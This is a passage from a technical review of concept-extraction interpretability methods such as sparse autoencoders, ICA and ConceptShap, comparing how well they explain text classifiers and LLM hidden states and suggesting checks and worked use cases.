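The simulators seem to have been solving the classification task instead of predicting the classifier. Given only the task description and class names, Qwen scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would score only 50%, so Qwen must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. This could happen if the same texts are hard for both models. On IMDB, the simulators gave the correct label more than 90% of the time in the simplest versions of the test, but matched the classifier only about half the time.

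An example from the biographies shows that the concepts mattered little. When the options were dentist, physician and surgeon, the main SVD concept shown for "dentist" was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against that class. The SAE's concept was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", which counted in favour of it. The SAE's description is more useful for recognising a dentist, yet both methods scored 0.712.

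The simulators may still have used the explanations sometimes. The clearest gains came on an emotion dataset whose labels included anger, annoyance and neutral, which are hard to tell apart. Explanations may help more when the simulator can't easily work out the answer from the text. Telling the simulator to copy the classifier even when it disagreed didn't solve the problem and generally lowered scores.

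### Naming the class as an explanation

Hiding the class names lets explanations help the simulator in the wrong way, by revealing what the classes are. If a concept described as "dentistry, teeth" counts towards Class_3, the simulator can conclude that Class_3 means "dentist" and go back to classifying the texts itself. This could easily happen with an example prompt in the original study, for which NMF had found separate concepts for attorneys, nurses, photographers, psychologists, surgeons, teachers, journalists, dentists and professors. Nearly all of their word lists included the name of the occupation.

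In the replication, Poché and colleagues tested this with a control called classes-as-concepts. Its only concepts are the classes, so it explains the answer "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". This doesn't show how the classifier reaches its answers, but when the class names were hidden, the control beat every real method. It scored on average 0.138 above having no explanation and 0.022 above the SAE.

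The SAE's own gain was therefore about 0.116, or five-sixths of what the control gained by revealing the class names. The test can't rule out that five-sixths of the SAE's gain came from leakage, though it doesn't show that it did. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough to prevent leakage, because words like "teeth" would still reveal them.

With the class names visible, the control was only 0.002 better than no explanation, which wasn't statistically significant. Revealing the names doesn't help in these runs, so they give a cleaner comparison of the real methods. The SAE beat each of the other five by an average of 0.013 to 0.018, and all five differences were significant. Among those five, the only significant difference was ICA's lead over SVD.

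SAEs, ICA and some form of NMF did better than PCA and SVD in both studies, which used different classifiers and simulators. The order of the top three is much less certain, because NMF came first in only one study and partly because NMF and Semi-NMF are different methods. It also isn't clear how much of the top three's advantage comes from explaining the classifier and how much from word lists that identify the classes.

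### Making the test harder to bypass

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more texts that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier mislabeled 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 20%. They also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, a leakage control such as classes-as-concepts, several simulators, and enough random seeds for stable results. Researchers should report the size of each improvement as well as its statistical significance.

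They also suggest using better simulators. Those in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't use extended reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of the explanations. But stronger models might also be better at solving the task without explanations, so the choice of texts probably matters more.

Counterfactual simulation could be another test. An observer could see the basketball story, the answer World and the three ClassifSAE concepts, then predict the model's answer after someone deletes "(AFP) AFP". Knowing about the agency credit would help with this prediction much more than being told again that the model answered World. The prediction would still need to be checked against the original model, because the explanation might be wrong.

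### Studies with people

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant human comparison. It tests its method against several others, including ConceptShap and *COCKATIEL* (2023), which uses NMF to explain text classifiers. ConceptShap and COCKATIEL each extracted 20 concepts from a RoBERTa classifier.

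In the simulation test, 24 people predicted the classifier's answers to 20 beer reviews and 20 news stories, with three people judging each item. They first classified the texts without help and then saw an explanation.

| Dataset | No explanation | ConceptShap | NMF (COCKATIEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 80.8% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| AG News | 70.8% | 78.3% | 83.3% |

NMF did better on both datasets, but the samples were small. There were 60 judgements per method on each dataset, and NMF led by three judgements on AG News and eight on beer reviews. ConceptShap's explanations also made people less confident. On AG News, their average confidence rating fell from 4.44 without an explanation to 3.80 with one.

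Participants could see the explanation while predicting the answer, which ConSim deliberately avoids. The explanation showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so it could reveal the answer even if participants learned nothing about the classifier. The table may therefore mainly show that NMF's explanations revealed the answer more clearly than ConceptShap's did.

A separate test avoids this problem because it measures only whether concepts are coherent. People saw four highlighted examples and tried to pick the one that didn't belong to the same concept as the others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across seven datasets, their accuracy averaged 73% for NMF and 59% for ConceptShap. NMF led on six datasets and tied on the seventh. NMF may have benefited, at least on hotel reviews, from extracting concepts from shorter pieces of text, which are easier to compare.

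Sun and colleagues also used a language model to judge how many of the concepts were distinct. Depending on the dataset, three to eight of ConceptShap's 20 concepts (15–40%) were distinct, compared with 35–65% of NMF's. This supports the suspicion that duplicates caused ConceptShap's low flip rates in the direct comparison, although the classifiers were different.

The user studies by Yeh and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues didn't ask people to predict a text classifier's answers.

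In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students half an hour to explore the SAE features of an AG News classifier. The students generally liked the software, but some doubted the quality of the features, partly because they couldn't interpret them or reproduce their behaviour with test sentences. They also wanted to read whole stories, because short excerpts sometimes left out the context needed to understand a feature. The study didn't measure whether the features helped the students predict the classifier's decisions, or compare SAEs with another method.

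No published study appears to have compared how well ConceptShap, ICA and SAEs help people predict a text classifier's decisions. Poché and colleagues cite evidence that language models' results often correlate with people's, but acknowledge that human observers might rank the methods differently.

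## ICA and sparse autoencoders compared on general text

ICA and standard SAEs learn from hidden states alone, so researchers can also compare them on ordinary text, where the model predicts the next token rather than classifying. ConceptShap needs a decision to train on, and none of the studies covered here includes it. ICA did much worse than SAEs in an influential 2023 comparison but did much better in 2026, when Liu and Han tested their improved procedure for fitting it.

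### The 2023 test

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs with ICA, PCA, random directions and the hidden state's own coordinates. They trained the SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional hidden state. The SAEs in the main comparison had twice as many features as the hidden state has dimensions.

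To measure how easy a direction is to explain, they used an automatic procedure from OpenAI:

1. Find the 20 short passages in which the direction is most active. Show GPT-4 five of them, with the activation at each token, and ask it to describe what the direction responds to.
2. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation at each token of ten other passages. Five of these activate the direction strongly and five are random.
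3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the direction's score.

A perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0. Many SAE features were hard to describe. Among the first five features in one layer, one for words beginning with W scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

ICA was the best of the alternatives to the SAE. Averaged over 150 directions per method, SAE features scored far higher than ICA components in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth. ICA had caught up by the fifth of the six layers, and the SAE scored only slightly higher in the last.

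Cunningham and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the SAE's lead. The first was that ICA components could be harder to describe because they have some value on every token, while SAE features are inactive on most. Keeping only the strongest ICA components at each token, as many as the SAE had active features on average, closed only a small part of the gap. The second was that an SAE can have more directions than ICA. But SAEs with fewer features than dimensions were about as easy to explain as larger ones, so this didn't account for the lead.

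Liu and Han object that this test used the standard FastICA program from the scikit-learn library without adapting it to language models. Standard FastICA often fails to converge on language models' hidden states, so some of the 2023 components may not have converged. Cunningham and colleagues also fitted ICA on only about 4 million hidden states because it was slow to converge.

The objection is plausible, but Liu and Han didn't repeat the 2023 scoring with their own components, so we don't know how much of the gap a better fit would close. The scoring may also have hurt ICA. GPT-4 saw only the passages with the highest activations, and the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary. If a component's meaningful side was negative, GPT-4 would have described the wrong side.

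### Labelling random components

Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million hidden states per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For comparison, Google trained each of its public SAEs for Gemma 2 on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Liu and Han then picked 50 converged components at random from each model, and experts labelled the side of each component that had the strongest activation.

The experts proposed a label from the top examples and tested it on new sentences. They labelled one GPT-2 component "gaming language". Its activation was 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

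| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The experts could therefore label 142 of the 150 components. A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing, for each component, some sentences that should activate it and some that shouldn't. This expert judged 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported.

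The second check wasn't blind, because the expert saw the original label first. It also made some components look less interesting. For example, one component's label changed from "Scientific research, citation" to the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list. Nearly half of the components responded to a particular word or to a feature of its form, such as its first letter, and these are the easiest kind to label.

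The failures are consistent with ICA's inability to separate Gaussian sources. None of the eight components with an excess kurtosis of 1 or less got a label with high or medium confidence. A very low kurtosis therefore suggests that a component will be hard to label, but kurtosis is a poor guide to readability in general. Among the SAE features in the 2023 test, it correlated only weakly with the explanation score (0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table).

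The study's main gap is that Liu and Han didn't label a sample of SAE features in the same way. Their results show that people can usually make sense of ICA components, but not whether SAE features would have been easier or harder to interpret. Their high-confidence rate of 85% also can't be compared with the automatic scores from 2023, because the two measure different things.

### Finding and removing a news topic

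*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight tests of SAE quality that other researchers now use widely. Liu and Han ran two of them on ICA and public SAEs, and also ran the first of the two on PCA. The AG News categories can illustrate both tests.

Sparse probing measures whether a few directions are enough to recognise a concept. For the category World, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many stories and average each direction's activation over all the tokens in a story.
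2. Pick the k directions whose averages differ most between World stories and other stories.
3. Train a linear classifier, or probe, on those k numbers alone and measure its accuracy on new stories.

If accuracy is high with k = 1, a single direction nearly captures the category. Liu and Han counted the two sides of each ICA component as separate directions, so that the probe could use either.

ICA was competitive with the public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA. To check whether ICA benefits from offering a shorter list of features to choose from, Liu and Han also tested Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma. These arrange their features in nested groups so that the first group can serve as a small SAE. The small SAEs did worse than ICA.

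The other test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether a concept can be removed without damaging others. It first trains a separate probe on the hidden states for each of the four news categories. For the World category, for example, it then sets the N directions most associated with World to zero, rebuilds the hidden state and runs all four probes on it. The score is the World probe's fall in accuracy minus the average fall for the other three. If the World probe falls from 95% to 70% and the others fall by 5 percentage points on average, the score is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

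ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of directions. As they removed more, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it, partly because ICA has fewer directions. GPT-2's 768 ICA components have 1,536 sides, so removing 500 sides would take away about a third of them, while removing 500 features from an SAE with 30,000 would take away less than 2%. This makes it much harder to avoid damaging other categories with ICA.

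Liu and Han plot these results as curves instead of giving a table, so it is hard to put a number on ICA's lead.

### How reliable the two tests are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives good reason to discount the TPP result. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. He used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for the difference to be reliable when each SAE is tested only once.

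| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 features removed, a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high before anyone could be confident that it was better.

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial hidden states built from known directions and compared each test's scores with how well the SAEs had recovered those directions. For sparse probing with single known concepts, the rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many features the probe could use. For TPP, it was −0.03 with 10 features removed, 0.46 with 100 and 0.60 with 500. TPP is therefore least informative when few features are removed, which is where ICA did best. On the real model,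 TPP scores also fell as SAEs trained for longer when 50 or more features were removed. Chanin recommends against using TPP.

TPP may also favour ICA for a reason unrelated to the quality of its concepts. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that SAEs with more than 400 active features per token did unexpectedly well on it. The results of Narayanaswamy and colleagues show the same tendency, with a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma scoring 1.0 out of 100 with 20 active features and 17.6 with 160. Nearly every ICA component is active on every token, so ICA could have the same advantage. Nobody seems to have tested this. Liu and Han cite the audit and caution against relying on TPP alone.

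The sparse-probing result is better evidence. However, many SAEs get similar scores on sparse probing, so a near-tie is only weak evidence that two methods are equally good. In the artificial data, a probe given 16 features could detect single concepts with over 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE, although the SAEs differed widely in how well they had recovered the true directions. Karvonen and colleagues also found a narrow range of scores among real SAEs. Sparse probing does at least distinguish ICA from PCA, which suggests that looking for non-Gaussian directions works better than looking for high-variance ones.

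Chanin tested only SAEs, so the noise in ICA's scores could be larger or smaller.

### Ordinary probes as a baseline

Even a good sparse-probing score doesn't show that a decomposition is useful for detecting concepts, because someone with labelled examples can train a probe directly on the hidden state. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on hidden states across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences.

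They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe on the hidden state and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options. On Gemma 2 9B, the practitioner would have chosen the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, and they didn't beat a simple logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

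SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the texts were translated into French, the feature's AUC was 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms", with no indication of this limitation.

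The study's results also depended heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. The share rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues took each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the text but still limited the ordinary probes to the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens.

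The study didn't include ICA, but ICA can't make a concept linearly detectable if it wasn't already so in the hidden state. This is because a full set of ICA components is an invertible linear transformation of the (normalised) hidden state, so any linear probe on all the components has an exact equivalent on the hidden state. ICA can, however, gather the information about a concept into fewer numbers.

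Concept extraction can still be useful, since explaining a decision requires more than detecting a concept that someone has already named. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two groups well but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on that dataset could have learned this shortcut without anyone noticing. The researchers could also find the shortcut without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over millions of other tokens and checking where it was most active. But a single probe gives only one direction to inspect, while an SAE or ICA can separate several reasons for the same prediction.

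### Whether they find the same concepts

If ICA and SAEs do about equally well at sparse probing, they might be finding the same directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, measured by absolute cosine similarity. Most components had a moderately close match, and this changed little from layer to layer. The table shows the lowest, median and highest similarity among the randomly chosen components.

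| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

A long list of directions will contain one fairly close to any given component by chance. Among 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. The lowest values in the table are therefore no better than chance, but the medians are far above it.

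The two methods can find the same concept even when the similarity is only 0.44. GPT-2's ICA component for the word "after" had this similarity to its closest SAE feature, and that feature was the most active in the whole SAE on the token that activated the component most strongly. But the closest features to the three worst-matched components were inactive on those components' top examples.

Part of the disagreement between ICA and an SAE may come from the SAE's own instability, since SAEs trained with different random seeds often differ. Measuring how well two SAEs match each other in the same way would help show how much. The comparison also runs in only one direction. A public SAE has many times more features than ICA has components, so it must contain many that ICA doesn't represent separately.

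Where the two methods overlap, researchers can use one to check the other. An ICA component in Gemma seemed to respond to stories centred on a woman. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of SAE features, described the closest SAE feature as "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han measured that feature's activation at 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel and beauty. Changing "she" to "he" reduced it to 77, and replacing the interests with cars, football and video games reduced it to 41. All three sentences are equally positive, so the public description was incomplete or wrong.

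The two methods also differ in how much of a sentence their features respond to. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. An ICA component for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the strongest SAE features mostly peaked on a single token or a very short phrase. This makes sense because SAE training penalizes every active feature at every token, and ICA doesn't. The broader activation could help ICA at sparse probing, where the probe uses averages over the whole text, because a component that stays active for a whole passage adds more to the average than a brief peak of the same height. However, the evidence comes from a few example sentences, not a systematic count.

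### Why ICA did poorly with 20 components

These results seem to conflict with the benchmark by Le Bail and colleagues, in which ICA's concepts were incoherent and removing one rarely changed a classifier's answer, but the two sets of tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Tests on general text | Classifier benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Up to the number of dimensions (768 to 2,304) | 20 |
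| Hidden states | A million, from random positions in documents | One per text, taken where the model forms its answer |
| Positive and negative sides | Separate | Together |
| Components that count towards the score | In the SAEBench tests, those most closely related to the category | All 20, averaged |
| What the score measures | Whether a few components identify or control a category | Whether removing a component changes the answer, and whether its texts are alike |

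The last two differences alone show that the results don't contradict each other. ICA could have a few excellent components for World among hundreds of irrelevant ones and still do very well at sparse probing, because sparse probing uses the labels to pick out the good ones. In the classifier benchmark, every irrelevant component lowers ICA's average, and the way the benchmark counts active texts lowers ICA's flip rate further.

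How much the other differences matter is unknown. The small number of components seems most likely to matter, because the initial PCA step may discard narrower concepts such as "basketball". That would leave ICA with broad concepts, for which its signal is often weak.

The position of the hidden state probably matters too. In the left-to-right classifiers, it comes from the token just before the answer, which is the same for every text. A component that responds only to the current word, like the one for "after", would therefore have the same value every time and couldn't explain any decisions. Many of the components that the experts labelled easily respond only to the current word, so the high labelling rate on general text may not carry over to classifiers. This can't explain why ICA did worse than an SAE, because SAE features that respond to single words would also be constant.

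Classifier states themselves don't seem to be what held ICA back on the benchmark, since ICA did about as well as SAEs on fine-tuned classifiers in the original simulatability study by Poché and colleagues. That study allowed more components and described both sides of each, so the benchmark's set-up may have been the cause. But this is weak evidence, because simulators can do well without learning much about the classifier.

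Model size is an unlikely explanation. The tests on general text used models with up to about 2 billion parameters, and the classifier benchmark used models with up to 8 billion, but ICA's flip rate on the benchmark was low for the small models too. Testing ICA on much larger models will require new software because the current version holds all the hidden states in memory at once. ICA Lens' *Future projects* page lists this as an obstacle for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

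A direct test would be to fit a full set of ICA components to one of the classifiers, treat the two sides of each component separately, and let a regression choose 20 of them, as it did for the plain SAE. AG News would be the best dataset to start with because it has 120,000 training texts. TweetEval Offensive has only 12,000, which, with one hidden state per text, is probably too few to determine thousands of directions reliably.

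## Choosing a method for a given question

The choice of method depends on whether the goal is to find out what drove a decision or what a model represents. ClassifSAE is the best-supported method for explaining a classifier's decisions, since its concepts were the most coherent in the direct comparison and removing one changed the label fairly often. HI-Concept is an alternative when a large effect on the output matters more than readable concepts. ICA or a standard SAE makes more sense for a general survey of a model, because training on one task's labels would favour concepts that matter to that task.

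The choice also depends on how many concepts are wanted. ConceptShap and HI-Concept suit lists short enough for a person to read, such as 20 concepts. ICA can return as many components as the hidden state has dimensions, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of features. A person can't read 65,000 features, so using a large SAE also requires a way to select the ones relevant to the question.

All the methods need the model's hidden states, so none of them works on a model behind a service that returns only text. ConceptShap and HI-Concept must also run the model's later layers during training. ClassifSAE needs only stored hidden states and predicted labels, while ICA and standard SAEs need only the hidden states. Testing a concept by ablation requires running the later layers, whichever method found the concept.

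The amount of text matters most for methods trained from scratch. Le Bail and colleagues say that ClassifSAE needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 texts. That may be too few to estimate a full set of ICA components if each text supplies only one hidden state. A published SAE is already trained, so the user needs only enough labelled texts to pick out relevant features. *Qwen-Scope* reports that its toxicity classifier kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the labelled texts.

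### What training costs

Le Bail and colleagues timed three methods on AG News with one NVIDIA A100 graphics card. These are the training times in minutes for four of their seven models.

| Method | BERT | Pythia-1B | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptShap | 9 | 24 | 33 | 46 |
| HI-Concept | 11 | 31 | 56 | 84 |
| ClassifSAE | 3 | 5 | 14 | 14 |

ICA and the plain SAE were not timed, but the plain SAE should take about as long as ClassifSAE because it is the same size and trains on the same number of hidden states.

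ConceptShap is slower because every training step runs the decoder's output through f₂, the rest of the model, and then passes gradients back through f₂ to adjust the decoder and the concept directions. Both passes are needed even when f₂'s weights are frozen. Training therefore takes more compute at earlier layers, where f₂ is larger. In a Llama model with 32 layers, f₂ contains one layer if the user picks layer 31 and 16 layers if the user picks layer 16. HI-Concept adds more passes through f₂ to measure the effect of masking concepts. ClassifSAE doesn't use f₂ in training, so the compute it needs depends on the size of the hidden state and not on the layer.

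Some of the gap comes from the settings. ConceptShap went through the 120,000 stories 100 times in batches of 128, or about 94,000 training steps. ClassifSAE took 20,000 steps with batches of 500. Larger batches might make ConceptShap faster.

All of these times are acceptable for one layer of one classifier, but they matter more for comparing layers and random seeds. Running five seeds at each of Llama's 32 layers would take about 38 hours with ClassifSAE and at least 120 hours with ConceptShap.

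Training an SAE on general text takes far more computing resources. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of hidden states (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes).

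A single SAE is more manageable. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 hidden states in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features, using eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. But storing the hidden states for one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes. By comparison, Pythia-1B's hidden states for the AG News training set, one per story, take up about a gigabyte.

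Researchers also train SAEs on much less text. Leask and colleagues used 300 million tokens for GPT-2 Small. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens, although the researchers first used 500 million to work out how to whiten the hidden states. ICA needs even less data. Liu and Han used a million hidden states for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, which take up about 9 gigabytes per layer.

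### Which layer to use

The layer that best preserves a decision can differ from the one with the most coherent concepts. But when Le Bail and colleagues tested Pythia-1B (AG News) and GPT-J (offensive tweets) layer by layer, ConceptSim and recovery accuracy were both generally higher in the upper layers.

In one exception, Pythia-1B, ConceptSim rose slightly in the earliest layers, perhaps because concepts there captured stable patterns of words or grammar. In another, GPT-J, it peaked in the middle layers, at about the depths where recovery accuracy dipped. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the model had organised the text into coherent concepts there but hadn't yet aligned them with its answer. A coherent list of concepts from a middle layer may therefore explain the decision less well than a slightly less coherent list from a later one.

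For a classifier, it makes sense to start extracting concepts at the second-to-last layer and work backwards as long as recovery accuracy stays high, say above 95%. Concepts from earlier layers are more likely to show steps towards the decision, whereas a concept just before the output may only duplicate the label. Results from two classifiers aren't enough to establish how far back one can usually go.

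Choosing a layer is quicker when SAEs have already been published for every layer of the model. In its toxicity test, the Qwen team ranked layers by how well each one's best single feature separated toxic from clean texts. The top-ranked layer was usually the best, or close to the best, at classifying new texts. Ablation is still needed to show that the model uses the feature.

### Software and published SAEs

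*Interpreto*, a library that Poché and colleagues released in December 2025, includes ICA, PCA, K-means, several forms of NMF and five types of SAE, along with tools for naming concepts and measuring their importance. Its list of methods doesn't include ConceptShap, HI-Concept or ClassifSAE. One of its examples extracts 20 concepts from Qwen3-0.6B using 100 news stories and uses GPT-4.1-nano to name them, in under three minutes on a consumer graphics card.

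The speed of such a run can give false confidence. In another example, the concepts for the category World include "Recurring topics and formal reporting language", which could describe almost any news story. Poché and colleagues note that an uninterpretable concept may come from a bad model, a bad set of directions or a bad naming method, with no reliable way to tell which.

Anyone who wants to use ConceptShap will probably have to adapt research code. Le Bail and colleagues have published the code for their experiments but intend it only for research, so a company would need to check the licence or write its own version. Liu and Han have released their ICA code, the fitted components for three models and a website for exploring them.

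For SAEs, the first step is to look for a published set that matches the model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE also has a version for the instruction-tuned model, made by training the SAE further on conversations. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page has instructions for loading them with SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs. Future models may not get the same coverage, since the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

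### When the answer is open-ended

ConceptShap needs a defined set of labels because its training maximises the probability of a label. A general LLM instead gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it answers a question with "yes" or "no", one can add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word and use the two totals as label probabilities. For example, if the totals are 0.54 for "yes" and 0.36 for "no", rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.60 and 0.40.

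The log-odds, log(0.54/0.36) = 0.41, are a useful measure for ablation. They fall to 0 if removing a concept makes the two answers equally likely, and they also show changes too small to flip the answer.

These methods are harder to apply when the LLM's answer is a whole paragraph. Another model could label each paragraph as, say, "recommends approval" or "recommends refusal", but f₂ gives the probabilities of the next token, not of these labels. ConceptShap would therefore need a new classifier in place of f₂, and completeness would then describe that classifier rather than the LLM. ClassifSAE could learn from such labels because it trains its own classifier, but that wouldn't show that its concepts affect what the LLM writes. To test this, one would have to generate several answers with the concept intact and several with it ablated at every token, then compare them.

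ICA and standard SAEs don't need defined outcomes, so they can be used on any text the model writes. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the SAE features by how active they were on the answer and found a strongly active feature for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and left the intended English response.

Suppressing a feature for Chinese is a useful repair, but it only partly explains why the model switched languages, because it would probably stop the model from writing Chinese whatever had caused the switch. Finding the cause would require testing which features on the tokens just before the first Chinese word made that word more likely.

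### Checks for any method

Five checks apply to all the methods, although the details vary.

- Other seeds. Train again with at least two other random seeds, match the concepts between runs, and rely only on those that come back. For ICA, it is also worth drawing a new sample of text. *Gemma Scope 2* includes extra seeds at four depths in each model, but only for one combination of SAE size and sparsity.
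- PCA and random directions. Put the same number of PCA directions through the same tests. Then replace each concept direction with a random one and change the hidden state by the same amount. Most random directions have little effect in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a stricter control is the difference between the hidden states of two random texts, scaled to the same length.
- A linear probe. Label a few hundred texts for a named concept and train a logistic regression on their hidden states. If it finds the concept in many texts where the concept activation is zero, the name is too broad or the method has missed part of the concept.
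- Ablation. Add to the original hidden state the difference between the reconstruction without the concept and the full reconstruction. For an SAE, this means subtracting z_j v_j from h. It leaves everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct in place. Ablate related concepts together as well, in case they carry the same information.
- Held-out texts. Choose and name the concepts on one set of texts and measure their effects on another. Then edit some texts to add or remove the concept and run the original model on them.

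The probe is worth including because published results disagree. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that SAE features outperformed hidden states in safety-related classification tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage on average when they included a wide choice of ordinary probes in the comparison.

### A bank's complaint classifier

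Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a model the size of Pythia-1B to sort complaints into eight equally common categories. The bank has 20,000 complaints held out from fine-tuning and wants to know why the model sends some to the wrong department.

ClassifSAE is the best choice here because the question is about decisions, the bank has the predicted labels, and 20,000 texts is within the range that Le Bail and colleagues recommend. HI-Concept might find concepts with larger effects, but the staff who handle complaints have to be able to read them.

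The bank could train on 16,000 complaints and keep 4,000 for testing, but it should change some of the benchmark's settings. The 10% limit on how often a concept may be active suits AG News, where each label covers 25% of stories. With eight categories, each label covers only 12.5% of complaints, so a concept could nearly match a label with little penalty. A limit of 5% would keep the same proportion. The bank may also want 40 concepts instead of 20, to allow about five per category.

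Processing 10 million hidden states during training would use each of the 16,000 complaints 625 times, compared with about 83 times for each AG News story. The bank should therefore track recovery accuracy on the 4,000 test complaints and stop training when accuracy no longer improves.

On an A100, one run should take about five minutes, so five seeds would take less than half an hour. The bank can then drop concepts that don't reappear across seeds and compare the rest with 40 PCA directions and random directions. Suppose a concept that leads the classifier to send complaints to the cards department responds to a standard line that the mobile app adds to every message. A probe can show whether the concept is active whenever the line is present. Ablating the concept in misrouted test complaints would show whether it affects the predicted label. The most direct test is to delete the line and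 run the classifier again.

### A new open model without SAEs

Suppose a laboratory releases a model with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, and nobody has published SAEs for it. A researcher who wants to see what kinds of concepts the model contains, rather than explain a particular decision, would naturally start with ICA. Liu and Han present ICA as a way to find out where training a larger dictionary would be worthwhile.

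The researcher could start with four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. McDougall and colleagues used these depths for their more detailed sets of SAEs. A million hidden states from random positions in ordinary text would take about 10 gigabytes per layer. The researcher can then use the *ICA Lens* procedure to look for up to 2,560 components in each layer.

A random sample of components gives a fairer picture of ICA than a selection of the most striking ones. An analyst can draw 50 from each layer, label both sides of each, and test the labels on new sentences. The share of components with a clear label gives a rough idea of how much readable structure ICA has found. Labelling 50 PCA directions and 50 random directions in the same way, without telling the annotators which are which, would show how much of that success comes from people's ability to find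 patterns in anything.

Refitting with a different seed and another million hidden states shows which components are stable. For the few components the researcher wants to write about, a linear probe can test whether the label fits the whole concept. Ablation can test whether removing the component changes next-token probabilities on held-out text as expected. For example, removing a component for legal language should make legal terms less likely in contracts and have little effect on recipes.

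If one layer looks especially interesting but its components seem too broad, the next step could be to train an SAE on that layer alone. Tens or hundreds of millions of tokens are a reasonable start for exploration, and the SAE can be trained further if its features vary too much between seeds.

### A loan recommendation

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 loan applications and wants to know what leads the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to approve them. If the auditor already suspects a particular factor, such as age, changing only the applicant's age and comparing the answers is a better first step than concept extraction, because it is simpler and gives more direct evidence.

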